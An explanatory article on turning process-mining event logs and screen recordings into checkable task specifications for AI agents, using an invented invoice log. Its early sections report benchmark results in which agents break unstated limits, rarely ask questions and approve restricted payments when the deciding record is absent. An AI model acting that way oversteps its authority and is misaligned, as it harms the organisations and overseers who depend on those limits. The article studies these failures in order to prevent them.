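# Deriving task specifications for AI agents from observed human workflows

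## What an agent's task specification needs and what an event log records

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by calling tools to do things like look up a record, send an email or release a payment. Companies now give agents work that clerks used to do, and someone has to describe that work to the agent. Business software already records some of that work, because it stores an entry whenever a person receives, checks or approves something. Process mining, a research field that began in the late 1990s, turns those entries into models of how the work runs. *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022) reports that thousands of organisations use it. The models describe what people did, but it is an open question how far they can also specify what an agent may do.

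The instruction "handle supplier invoices" leaves out details an agent needs. It doesn't specify whether the task ends with payment or with placing the invoice in a queue for someone else to pay, whether the agent must compare the invoice with the purchase order before asking for approval, or who can approve it and up to what amount. It also doesn't specify whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details if the invoice shows new ones, or whether it should pay, ask or wait if the amounts differ by four euros. An experienced clerk knows all of this, though perhaps not from any document.

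Such gaps do measurable damage, and the damage depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or absent. It reports 20,160 runs, using five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tool calls). With unclear goals, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. With unclear constraints, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. This last drop does not measure disobedience, because the evaluators held every run to the full set of constraints, including those the agent had never seen, and made forbidden tools available to it. The results still fit the invoice agent's situation well. If its goal is vague, it will often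 fail to finish and someone will notice, but if its limits are vague, it will probably pay the invoice even when it shouldn't.

Agents often don't ask for information they lack. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models may ask more often. But asking helps less with limits than with goals. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question an agent asked had brought it the complete instructions, it would have finished more of its work but still committed most of the constraint violations. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing it sees suggests that the rule exists.

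Even a careful request can leave it unclear whether the agent has permission to act. In an example from *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), an accounts-payable supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in another record lowers it to 50,000. The agent must refuse if the notice is already in force and should approve if it takes effect later, but the request is the same in both cases. In a controlled study with six models, agents carried out the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when Zhao and Lin removed the deciding evidence, compared with 3.5% when the records plainly withheld permission. Four privacy tasks account for most of that difference, so it may not hold generally. Still, a specification has to identify the record that determines whether the agent has permission and define what the agent should do if that record is missing.

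Written procedures, the obvious remedy, go out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors back to their instructions, describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent followed a standard procedure that reserved extra checks for invoices of $50,000 and above, but company policy had since changed to require a procurement review above $25,000. The supplier's record carried a flag for that review, which the agent ignored because the procedure did not mention the field. A record of what clerks actually do would have helped here only if the clerks had changed their habits when the policy changed.

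### What a checkable specification contains

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing the task into steps. They also argue that the right degree of control depends on the task, including how easily the result can be verified and whether it can be undone. A payment is hard to recover once sent, so it should have tighter limits than a draft letter to the supplier.

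A task contract is a useful way to write down such limits. It states the starting state, the goal state, the allowed and forbidden changes, and the checks that decide whether a run was acceptable. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) developed executable contracts for the narrower purpose of deciding whether an altered test case still tests the original task, but their definition also applies here. They distinguish a task from its wording and from any one plan for finishing it. Their contract for paying an invoice protects the amount, the currency and the link between the invoice and its payee, and it accepts either of two payment routes. An agent that takes the backup route because the usual one is down has therefore done the same task by another plan, while an agent that pays someone else has done a different task, even if it followed the usual steps.

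Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts the software engineering practice of writing down what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. An agent's specification covers the caller's authority, the evidence required, the requests that fall within the task, the acceptable outcomes, how to grade the run, and limits on time, cost and tool calls. Song also distinguishes three ways of not finishing. The agent asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous, abstains when the evidence is missing or contradictory, and escalates when a human ought to decide. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases but doesn't test it in a controlled experiment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly provides for an agreed scope of autonomy, preferably recorded in fields such as allowed tools and maximum cost, with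 a time after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope.

For the invoice agent, then, a checkable specification has to settle at least the following:

- the starting state: which invoices belong to the agent, and which records must exist before it begins;
- the goal state, for instance that the supplier named on the invoice has received the right amount exactly once;
- the order of steps, wherever the order matters;
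- who may approve what amount, and which record proves it;
- forbidden changes, such as editing bank details or splitting an invoice to stay under an approval limit;
- limits on money, time and tools;
- the conditions under which the agent must ask, hold back or hand over to a person;
- the checks that decide whether a run was acceptable, and the data each check needs.

A demonstration of a task done properly will not reveal what is prohibited, so prohibitions need particular attention. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 test tasks for agents in customer-management software, uses six families of checks: on the agent's actions, their arguments, their order, the agent's response, the final state, and forbidden actions or states. Only 165 of the tasks check for forbidden actions or states. The designers included only the checks that suited each task, so this may not be an oversight, but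 for most of these tasks a passing score does not show what else the agent did.

### Cases, traces and variants

An event log is a record of work in which each entry names a case, an activity and a time, and often the person and data involved. A case is one instance of the work, here the handling of one invoice. A trace is the list of a case's activity names in order of time. For an agent, the trace is the ordered list of tool calls in one run. Cases with identical traces belong to the same variant. Extracting such a log from an accounting system is laborious, but we assume here that someone has done it.

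This example uses an invented log of 100 supplier invoices from an invented company. In the log, "receive" means a clerk registers the invoice, "match" means the clerk compares it with the purchase order and the delivery, "query" means the clerk asks someone about a discrepancy, and "approve" means a manager releases the invoice for payment.

| Variant | Trace | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | receive, match, approve, pay | 70 |
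| 2 | receive, match, query, match, approve, pay | 18 |
| 3 | receive, approve, match, pay | 6 |
| 4 | receive, match, pay | 5 |
| 5 | receive, match, approve, pay, pay | 1 |

The log has 432 entries. In the notation of van der Aalst and Carmona, who treat a simplified log as a multiset of traces (a set in which members can repeat), it reads

L = [⟨r,m,a,p⟩⁷⁰, ⟨r,m,q,m,a,p⟩¹⁸, ⟨r,a,m,p⟩⁶, ⟨r,m,p⟩⁵, ⟨r,m,a,p,p⟩¹]

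where each letter is the initial of an activity and each exponent counts cases.

Real purchasing logs are far messier. Van der Aalst and Carmona note that the process from purchase to payment often has thousands of variants, though many people think it is simple. A small share of the variants usually covers most of the cases (a fifth may cover four fifths), and the rare variants often contain most of the compliance problems. An analyst who drops the rare variants to simplify the analysis may be dropping the cases that a specification has to cover.

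The invented log covers little of what a specification must settle. It records the order of steps and how common each order was. If the entries also named people and amounts, an analyst could work out who approved what and perhaps guess at an approval limit. The log contains no goal, and the usual techniques will not supply one. According to *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), process models and mining methods typically deal with the order of activities and leave out goals. The log also contains no prohibitions. All 100 invoices ended in payment, but this is weak evidence that clerks may not reject an invoice, since perhaps no bad invoice arrived in those months.

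### Models, constraints and deviations

A process model formally describes which orders of activities are possible or allowed. Many process-mining methods use a Petri net, which has places (drawn as circles), transitions (drawn as squares, one for each activity) and tokens. The tokens sit in the places and mark how far a case has progressed. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to.

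For the invoices, five places are enough: *new*, *to match*, *matched*, *approved* and *paid*. "Receive" moves the token from *new* to *to match*, "match" moves it to *matched*, "approve" to *approved*, and "pay" to *paid*. "Query" moves it from *matched* back to *to match*, so the clerk has to match the invoice again. Replaying a trace means putting a token in *new* and firing the transitions in the order of the trace. The 70 plain invoices reach *paid*, and so do the 18 with a query. The other twelve get stuck at a transition that can't fire because the place it takes a token from is empty. This happens at "approve" when a manager approved before the clerk had matched, at "pay" when nobody approved, and at the second "pay" when the company paid twice.

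Each of those failures is a deviation, which means a difference between a trace and the model, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Measures such as fitness and alignment quantify the difference. The net also allows a clerk to query and match the same invoice ten times, which no clerk in this log did.

A constraint is a single checkable rule about a trace, such as "approval must come before payment", and it leaves everything else open. The net rejects the six invoices that a manager approved before matching, but they satisfy this constraint because approval still came before payment. Only the five unapproved payments violate it. The double payment also satisfies it, because approval came before both payments, so catching that case requires another constraint, "pay at most once".

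The meaning of a deviation depends on where the model came from. Van der Aalst and Carmona explain that if someone wrote the model as a standard, deviations are undesired behaviour, such as fraud or waste. If an algorithm learned the model from the log to capture the dominant behaviour, deviations are merely unusual. The net above could have come from either source and would look the same, but a rule that an agent may not pay without approval is very different from a record that its predecessors usually waited for approval.

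### Operational procedures and normative rules

That difference is central to *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by eighteen researchers from universities and companies including IBM, SAP and Meta. They want organisations to give agents a "frame", a set of boundaries within which the agent decides for itself, and they distinguish two sorts. An operational procedure consists of the steps normally taken to carry out a task. A normative rule defines what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, whichever steps are taken.

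Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a student assignment that arrives late. The normative rule is that the agent must reject any assignment submitted after the deadline. An operational procedure might add that when the agent rejects one, it must look up the student's name and ID, record them in the database, and email the student about the rejection. The researchers suggest that a single prohibition against deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student could replace those three steps. The agent could then send the email and update the database in either order.

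The prohibition gives the agent more freedom, but it rules out less than it appears to. An agent could reject the assignment, leave the file where it is and tell nobody. It would have deleted nothing, and so broken no prohibition, but the student would not know about the rejection. The specification therefore needs a goal state as well as prohibitions, which is one reason to ask for a whole task contract rather than only a list of bans.

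Neither of the two common notations shows which sort of statement one is reading. BPMN, the standard flowchart language for business processes, spells out the flow of activities and suits procedures. Declare, a language of constraint templates, is closer in form to normative rules because it limits behaviour without specifying each step. But Calvanese and colleagues point out that people typically use Declare to constrain execution, without marking a rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. "Approval before payment" has the same formula in Declare whether it is a legal duty or a habit of the accounts department.

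The authority behind a rule has to come from a source other than the event log. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026), a paper on process-management systems that use AI, lists some of these sources: law, as when a builder needs a permit before starting work; internal procedure, as when management decisions need a review; and strategy, as when a firm wants to keep its production costs under a threshold. A log may show that the permit came before the building work in many cases, but it does not contain the law that requires the permit.

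Calvanese and colleagues nonetheless see a role for logs. They list eliciting frames as an open research challenge, and suggest that language models could draft frames from written text and that rule mining could infer normative constraints from the traces of "well-behaved agents". Their use of "agent" includes human workers, so the clerks' log would qualify. The rule-mining proposal takes up only part of a sentence, with no method or test. It also requires someone to know already which traces are well behaved.

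In the invented log, that assumption largely determines whether mining finds the rule. Approval precedes payment for 95 of the 100 invoices, so a mining program that accepts any rule with 90% support will report this as a rule, and one that requires 100% will not. If someone excludes the five unapproved payments as bad behavior, the rule holds without exception, but only because that person already used the rule to decide which payments to exclude.

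The five invoices may have been for monthly rent, which a director had approved once for the whole year. In that case the payments were legitimate, and an agent bound by the mined rule would hold up the rent. Or a clerk may have skipped the check in a hurry. The activity names are consistent with both explanations. Frequency can't be used to tell which is right, because legitimate exceptions can be rare and shared bad habits can be common. Judging by results is not much more reliable, since all five suppliers may have been owed exactly what they received even if the payments skipped a control meant to catch occasional fraud.

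The manager who owns the process, an auditor, or a lawyer could decide which observed behaviour the agent may repeat. The decision could also fall to an analyst who leaves a filter at its default setting and never learns that there was a decision to make. That seems the worst option and the easiest to end up with. Song would give the job to a named business owner, who approves the agent's intended behaviour with the help of people who know the work. A mined rule could be presented to that owner as a question: "Five invoices went out without approval. Should the agent be able to do the same?"

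## Turning recorded human work into an event log

The invented log of 100 invoices already had its cases, activities and times. Preparing a real log often takes up to 80% of the effort in a process-mining project, according to *Domain experts in the loop* (Dormehl, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The people who prepare it make choices that affect which rules anyone can find later. They start either from the databases behind business software or from recordings of people's screens, mouse actions and keystrokes.

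### From database records to events

An accounting system stores its data mostly in tables. One row of its invoice table might hold the invoice number, the supplier, the amount, the date a clerk registered the invoice, the date a manager approved it and the manager's name. An analyst writes a query that turns each date into an event, so this row yields a "receive" event and an "approve" event, both with the invoice number as their case identifier. Payments are usually in another table, so the query has to join them to the right invoices. Dormehl and colleagues explain that the widely used XES file format makes it optional to record who acted, but a specification that limits who may approve what needs that information.

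The query can't recover data that the tables don't keep. If the system has a single "status" field and overwrites it at every change, an invoice that a manager rejected on Monday and approved on Thursday has the same record as one approved straight away. The lost rejection would have been better evidence of a limit than any number of approvals.

### How the choice of case changes what the log shows

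Someone also has to decide what counts as a case. The invented log used the invoice, but that choice is less clear when one payment covers several invoices. In the example below, a company places two orders. The supplier delivers the first order in two parts, with an invoice for each part, and sends one invoice for the second order. One bank transfer then pays all three invoices, although nobody approved the second invoice.

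| Event | Day | Activity | Order | Invoice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | place order | O1 | | |
| 2 | 2 | place order | O2 | | |
| 3 | 9 | receive | O1 | I1 | |
| 4 | 9 | match | O1 | I1 | |
| 5 | 10 | approve | O1 | I1 | |
| 6 | 16 | receive | O1 | I2 | |
| 7 | 16 | match | O1 | I2 | |
| 8 | 17 | receive | O2 | I3 | |
| 9 | 17 | match | O2 | I3 | |
| 10 | 18 | approve | O2 | I3 | |
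| 11 | 20 | pay | O1, O2 | I1, I2, I3 | P1 |

If the case is the order, the trace for O1 is "place order, receive, match, approve, receive, match, pay". It satisfies the constraint "approval must come before payment", even though only one of the order's two invoices was approved. If the case is the invoice, the trace for I2 is "receive, match, pay", which violates the constraint. If the case is the payment, the violation again doesn't show, because the events of all three invoices fall into one trace that contains two approvals.

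Using the invoice as the case also has drawbacks. Event 11 appears in three traces, so anyone who counts payments will find three when the bank sent one. An analyst looking at each invoice separately also can't tell when a clerk has split a large purchase into two invoices to stay under an approval limit. To detect that, the analyst has to add up the invoices on the order. Process miners call the duplication of an event across cases *convergence* and the mixing of several invoices' events within one order *divergence*, and no single choice of case avoids both here.

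An object-centric log avoids the choice. It stores each event once, with links to every object the event involved, so event 11 is a single entry linked to two orders, three invoices and a payment. The analyst can then write the rule the company presumably wants, which is that every invoice linked to a payment must also be linked to an earlier approval. A second rule can limit the total per order. This only works if the source data records the links. If the payment table holds just a supplier and a total, someone has to work out which invoices the transfer covered.

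The same problem will come up when someone checks an agent's behaviour. An agent that handles thirty invoices in one run produces one trace, and a check for "approval before payment" over that whole trace would accept thirty payments after a single approval.

### From clicks to repeated routines

Business systems fail to record much of what clerks do. If a clerk compares an invoice with a delivery note in a spreadsheet and looks up the contract in an old email, the accounting system stores nothing until the clerk presses a button in it. Recording software can capture this work by saving every click and keystroke, often with screenshots. The result, a user interaction log, has exact times but no cases and no useful activity names. To turn it into an event log, someone has to find where one execution of a task ends and the next begins (segmentation), replace clicks with named activities (abstraction),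 and separate tasks that the worker switched between.

Companies first became interested in such recordings for robotic process automation, in which software "bots" repeat fixed sequences of clicks and copying. Robotic process mining is the search for sequences worth giving to a bot. *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a worker who copies student records from a spreadsheet into a web form. Copying one student's record takes 24 recorded interactions over nearly six minutes.

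Their program first discards interactions with no lasting effect, such as a copy that the worker never pasted. It then removes the data from each interaction and keeps the location, so that copying any student's name from column A counts as the same action. To segment the recording, it draws a graph in which each distinct action is a point and an arrow runs from one action to another if the second directly followed the first. When the worker starts another student, they repeat an earlier action, which closes a loop in the graph. Here the arrow from the "Submit" button back to the "New Record" button closes the loop, so the program cuts the recording between those two clicks.

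Next the program searches the segments for recurring sequences of actions, allowing for other actions in between. In the experiments, a sequence had to occur in at least a tenth of the segments. The program keeps the best candidate, removes its occurrences from the log and searches again.

A bot may not be able to perform a routine even if workers repeat it often. Leno and colleagues imagine a worker who fills in the same form 100 times with details heard over the phone. The clicks are regular, but a bot couldn't fill in the form because it has no access to the details. The program therefore checks whether earlier data in the routine determine the new value in each edit. It first looks for a transformation of text, such as rewriting 11/04/1986 as 11-04-1986. If it finds none, it looks for a dependency between fields. For example, a student's country of residence always determines whether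 the worker selects "domestic" or "international". Finally, the program merges routines that transfer the same data in a different order.

That dependency shows how narrow a rule derived from a log can be. It lists a status for only the five countries in the example, so it doesn't cover a student from France. The university may also use a different criterion that happened to match country of residence for these students. The test is still useful when it fails, because if the program can't derive a value from the recording, the worker probably got it from somewhere else, and the specification has to state where an agent can get it.

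Leno and colleagues tried the method on eleven logs with known routines, nine artificial and two acted out by one of the researchers. The overlap between the actions found and the true ones averaged more than 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) for ten of the eleven logs. They then had two employees of the University of Melbourne record themselves processing scholarship applications in their usual way. The program extracted five automatable routines from one recording, and the employee confirmed them. It extracted no correct routine from the other, because that employee kept several worksheets open and switched between them. Two recordings are too few to establish a success rate, but switching between worksheets is common.

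People also make mistakes, undo them, and vary the way they do the same job. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) describes a method for handling this noise. The user names the actions that complete a routine, such as saving a file or sending an email. A program cuts the recording after each of these actions, counts how often every action occurs in each piece, and groups pieces with similar counts. Each group is an event log for one routine, with a trace for every execution. Most earlier methods only listed which actions belonged to a routine, which isn't enough to learn the order of steps.

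In their main test, de Leoni and colleagues added noise to the nine artificial logs by deleting actions and inserting random ones, at rates of up to 0.4. Their method identified the right actions better than three earlier methods at every noise level. Its traces also generally fitted the true models better, though its lead shrank as the noise grew.

The fit was almost perfect on a real company's log, but this log was easy. Special events already marked the start and end of each routine. The researchers had also removed rare routines and executions that users abandoned by closing the window, which cut the log from 13,001 executions to 6,142. This filtering makes sense for building bots, but it may discard the best evidence for a task specification, since some users probably closed the window because they saw that something was wrong.

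### Task Model Induction

These methods depend on repetition, but a lot of office work never repeats the same sequence of clicks. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses a language model to interpret what the person was doing. Its method, Task Model Induction, has three stages.

In the first stage, the model compares the screenshots before and after each click or keystroke and describes what changed. A click at position (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". The model then groups these events into actions, such as editing a file, and the actions into activities, each with one immediate aim. It looks for action boundaries by working backward through the recording, because only later events confirm that a file had reached its new state. For activity boundaries it works forward, because the earlier context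 indicates when the person took up a new aim.

The second stage separates the tasks. The model compares each activity, in order, with short profiles of the tasks it has found so far. A profile contains a summary and a list of identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, which help the model recognize the same task when the person moves to another application. The model assigns each activity to the closest task or starts a new one. At the end, it merges tasks with the same objective.

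In the third stage, the model describes each task in two ways. An objective model divides the goal into subgoals, down to the individual activities. A procedure model arranges the activities into sequences and loops, with one type of loop for repeating steps across several items and another for repeating them until a condition holds. The method then reconciles the two. For example, if the objective model has a separate subgoal for each user account someone set up, but the procedure model has a single loop over the accounts, the final task model keeps the loop and puts the subgoals inside it.

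The procedure model has no branches. A classic theorem in computer science holds that sequence, iteration and selection (choosing between steps according to a condition) are enough to express any procedure. Jiang and colleagues leave out selection because a recording usually shows only the path the person took, without the alternatives or any explicit moment of decision. If a clerk pays an invoice that matches its order, the recording doesn't show what the clerk would have done with a mismatch. An event log with many cases can show branches. In the invented log, 18 of the 100 invoices took a detour through a query, although the analyst still has to guess how large a difference from the order triggers one.

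#### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 38 recorded sessions of people doing 15 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The sessions averaged 68 minutes and totaled 42.8 hours. Each session contained only one assigned task, so the researchers could not use the original recordings to test directly whether the method separates tasks. They therefore made 126 artificial sessions, each by taking recordings of 2 to 15 different tasks, cutting each recording into two to four pieces and shuffling the pieces together. The method's grouping of activities into tasks scored 0.974 for agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Its estimate of the number of tasks was off by about half a task on average.

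This result is strong, and the problem was hard because nearly all pairs of tasks shared an application, so the method couldn't simply sort by program. But it isn't the problem that someone building an event log needs to solve. Every piece contained at least ten activities, whereas a real clerk may glance at another matter for a few seconds. More importantly, the tasks in a session were always different from one another, whereas an accounts clerk switches between cases of the same task, such as invoice 4071 and invoice 4072. The experiment didn't test whether the method can tell those apart, though its use of identifiers might help.

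The second test evaluated the task models themselves. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 74.9% of the steps in the output of the paper's method to be accurate descriptions of what happened, against 30.3% for the best existing method of summarising workflows. The paper's summary describes the 74.9% more loosely, as the share of observed steps that the method reconstructed. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 87.8% and 68.6%, so the paper's method still led, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers ran the whole method three more times, it averaged 69.1% under GPT-5.5.

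The errors matter more for a specification than for a summary. With GPT-5.5, nearly a quarter of the nodes in the procedure models contained a step or detail absent from the recording. Accuracy also fell to 66.7% where people were correcting mistakes, which happened in 89% of the sessions. Those passages would be some of the most useful for telling an agent how to recover from a mistake.

The task models were still more useful to agents than the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues turned each one into a *skill*, a set of written instructions that an agent can load, and tested it on new instances of the same kind of task. Agents using these skills reached 18.57% accuracy, compared with 14.29% for the best alternative source of instructions. This is a relative gain of 30%, but from a low base.

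### Defects in the log and the rules they produce

A correctly formatted log can still misrepresent the work. Dormehl and colleagues distinguish a log's fitness for process mining, which concerns its structure, from its fitness for purpose, which depends on the analyst's question. For example, a log may help an analyst find out why invoices take three weeks but not who may approve them. They also report that no standard method exists for checking a log against its purpose.

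Missing events are the simplest defect. Suppose the invented log shows no approval for five invoices because a director approved them by email, outside the accounting system. The log then appears to contain five violations that never happened, and an analyst who trusts it may conclude that agents can sometimes pay without approval.

Software can fill such gaps, and Dormehl and colleagues cite work that uses language-model techniques to restore missing activities. For deriving limits, these repairs could do more harm than the gaps themselves. If a program learns that invoices normally have an approval and adds any that are missing, the approval rule will hold for all 100 invoices in the log, including any that the company actually paid without approval.

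Timestamps can put events in the wrong order when they record the time of data entry instead of the time of the work. If a manager approves invoices on paper all week and an assistant enters the approvals on Friday afternoon, an invoice that the company paid on Wednesday will appear to have been paid before it was approved. Systems that store only dates can also lose the order of events within a day. In the invented log, six invoices have "approve" before "match". The manager may have approved them too early. But if both events carried the same date and the export program broke ties alphabetically, "approve" would come first whatever the real order was. A rule that allowed agents to approve before matching would then be based on how the program sorted the events, not on how the manager worked.

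A rule derived from vague labels can be true but useless. If the system records approving, rejecting and holding an invoice all as "update status", the mined rule will be "update status before payment", and an agent that pays a rejected invoice will comply with it. The opposite problem occurs when two offices use different names for the same activity. Each name then appears in only some traces, so a program may find no rule at all.

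Work done by phone is the most dangerous omission, because the log may look complete without it. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, a careful clerk calls the supplier on a known number before changing anything. The system records only the change and the payment. From a hundred such traces, a program will infer that no check is needed, and an agent that follows this rule will be vulnerable to forged invoices. The clerk can quickly describe the call, which no algorithm can recover from the log. This is a good reason to involve the people who do the work, as Dormehl and colleagues recommend, before anyone derives a rule.

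### Consent to recording

Screen recordings capture a lot of activity unrelated to the task. Jiang and colleagues found personal browsing even in sessions people had recorded for research. Employees may have less freedom than research participants to refuse recording, and they have reason to care what happens to the recordings.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* that Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers in April 2026 to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta aimed to build agents that perform work tasks autonomously, according to Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), and said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

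Meta's employees could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried about exposing passwords, immigration documents and card details, and that some feared the data would help to replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. The programme was still on hold in September. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme resumed, but had not disclosed whether it had trained any models on the data.

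In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to select workers on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Meta says that people made those decisions (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). Whether or not the allegation is true, a recording detailed enough to instruct an agent can also be used to assess the person who made it, so employees have good reason to want firm limits on its use.

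Asking for consent also affects what the log contains. A clerk who pauses the recording for sensitive work will leave out steps such as changing a supplier's bank details, where an agent needs the tightest limits. Volunteers may work differently from colleagues who decline, and anyone who knows the software is running may follow the written procedure more closely than usual. These problems are a good reason to ask workers about the gaps, but they don't justify recording people without their agreement.

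Some privacy protections remove little useful information. A rule about who may approve an invoice needs the approver's role, not their name. A rule that nobody may approve an invoice they registered requires telling people apart, but a consistent code for each person is enough. Private content is harder to remove from screenshots. Jiang and colleagues recommend considering whether to remove it before a model processes the recording, but they haven't tested how much this would harm the resulting task models.

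## Learning process models and rules from the log

Process discovery means learning a process model or a set of constraints from an event log. The invented log of 100 invoices is small enough to do this by hand, and we assume for now that its entries are accurate. The result depends heavily on how an algorithm treats twelve of the invoices: six that a manager approved before the clerk matched them, five that nobody approved, and one that the company paid twice.

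### The directly-follows graph

The simplest model, which almost all process-mining tools can draw, is a directly-follows graph. It has a point for each activity, and an arrow runs from one activity to another if the second ever immediately followed the first in the same case. A number on each arrow shows how often this happened. The table below gives the graph for the invoices. Its rows are the activities that arrows leave, and its columns are the activities they reach. Every case begins with "receive".

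| From | match | query | approve | pay | end of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive | 94 | | 6 | | |
| match | | 18 | 89 | 11 | |
| query | 18 | | | | |
| approve | 6 | | | 89 | |
| pay | | | | 1 | 100 |

The arrow from "match" to "pay" has the number 11 because payment directly followed matching in eleven cases. Five of those invoices were paid without approval. The manager had approved the other six before the clerk matched them. The graph records only neighbouring pairs of activities, so it doesn't show the earlier approvals, and all eleven payments can look unapproved.

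For the same reason, the graph allows sequences that never occurred in the log. One arrow leads from "receive" to "approve" and another from "approve" to "pay", so an agent that may follow any path in the graph could pay an invoice without matching it, although a clerk matched every invoice in the log before payment. The graph also allows matching and approving to alternate endlessly. Van der Aalst and Carmona explain that such loops appear whenever two activities occur in no fixed order.

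### The inductive miner

The inductive miner is an algorithm that looks for more structure. It divides the activities into groups, divides the log in the same way, and repeats this on each part until every part contains only one activity. The result is a process tree, in which each leaf is an activity and each branching point specifies how the parts below it combine. To divide a group, the algorithm draws its directly-follows graph and tries four kinds of cut, in this order:

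- exclusive choice: no arrows run between the groups, so each case used only one of them;
- sequence: paths lead from earlier groups to later ones and never back;
- parallel: arrows run in both directions between every activity in one group and every activity in the others, and each group contains an activity that can come first and one that can come last;
- loop: one group contains all the first and last activities, and the other groups only lead from its end back to its start.

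In the full invoice log, arrows link all five activities, so there is no exclusive choice. No path leads back to "receive" and none leads from "pay" to a different activity, so the algorithm finds a sequence of "receive", then a group containing "match", "query" and "approve", then "pay".

The algorithm then looks only at the middle group's events, which form the trace "match, approve" 71 times, "match, query, match, approve" 18 times, "approve, match" six times and "match" five times. A sequence cut fails because "match" comes before "approve" in some cases and after it in others. A parallel cut works, with "match" on one side and "query" and "approve" on the other. Five cases contain nothing from the second side, so the algorithm makes that side optional, and it makes "query" optional within it. One case has two payments, so the algorithm also lets "pay" repeat.

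The finished tree has the agent receive the invoice, match it one or more times, and then pay it one or more times. Approval, perhaps after a query, is optional and runs in parallel with matching. The tree reproduces all 100 cases and, unlike the graph, requires a match before payment. It would still be a very poor specification. An agent could pay without approval, or pay the same invoice five times, because the algorithm has turned every lapse in the log into an option.

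### Filtering out rare paths

The usual remedy is to remove rare behaviour first. Suppose an analyst drops every variant with fewer than ten cases, which leaves the 70 plain invoices and the 18 with a query. Now nothing leads from "approve" back to "match", so the algorithm finds a longer sequence of "receive", then a loop of "match" and "query", then "approve", then "pay". In the loop, the clerk matches the invoice and may then query it and match it again. This model allows the same traces as the five-place Petri net described earlier.

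The model looks like a proper procedure, with compulsory approval and a single payment. But both requirements came from the filter, as the results at other settings show:

| Minimum cases per variant | Cases left | Approval | Payments per invoice | Order of match and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | optional | one or more | either |
| 2 to 5 | 99 | optional | exactly one | either |
| 6 | 94 | required | exactly one | either |
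| 7 to 18 | 88 | required | exactly one | match first |
| 19 to 70 | 70 | required | exactly one | match first, no queries |

Many tools offer this threshold as a slider. Moving it from five to six makes approval compulsory, and moving it from 18 to 19 means the agent can no longer ask about a discrepancy. An analyst who only wants a tidier diagram could make either change to the agent's rules without noticing.

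Two other filters cause different problems. An activity filter deletes rare activities but keeps the cases they came from. If it removes "query", 18 invoices appear to have been matched twice in a row for no reason. An arrow filter deletes rare arrows from the graph but leaves the log unchanged. With a minimum of ten, it removes the arrows with counts of 6 and 1 but keeps the arrow from "match" to "pay", which has a count of 11. Payment straight after matching then looks like an established route, although only five invoices skipped approval. Van der Aalst and Carmona warn that the order of filters can change the result, and that some tools edit the graph to save time when they should filter the log.

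In its basic form, the inductive miner guarantees that its model can reproduce every trace in the log it received, which process miners call perfect fitness. Its models are also always sound, meaning that a run can always reach the end without getting stuck. But the fitness guarantee covers only the log after filtering. With a minimum of ten cases, it covers 88 invoices and excludes the twelve that an auditor would most want to examine.

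Neither guarantee limits what else the model allows. Van der Aalst and Carmona point out that an event log contains no negative examples, meaning traces labelled as impossible or forbidden. When none of the four cuts fits, the algorithm can fall back on a part that allows the remaining activities in any order and any number of times. An agent would therefore have the fewest limits in the parts of the job where people's behaviour varied most, which may be where it needs the most limits.

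### Declare and its logic

A process tree allows only the routes it describes, whereas Declare constraints allow every trace that doesn't break them. Each Declare template has blanks for activities and a fixed meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf).

A formula in this logic is true or false at a position in a trace. The symbol □ means "at every position from here to the end", ◇ means "here or at some later position", and ◆ means "here or at some earlier position". ○ means "at the next position, which must exist", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". A formula holds for a whole trace if it is true at the first position.

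| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence(x) | ◇x | The company pays the invoice at least once. |
| At-most-one(x) | □(x → ¬○◇x) | After a payment, there is no further payment. |
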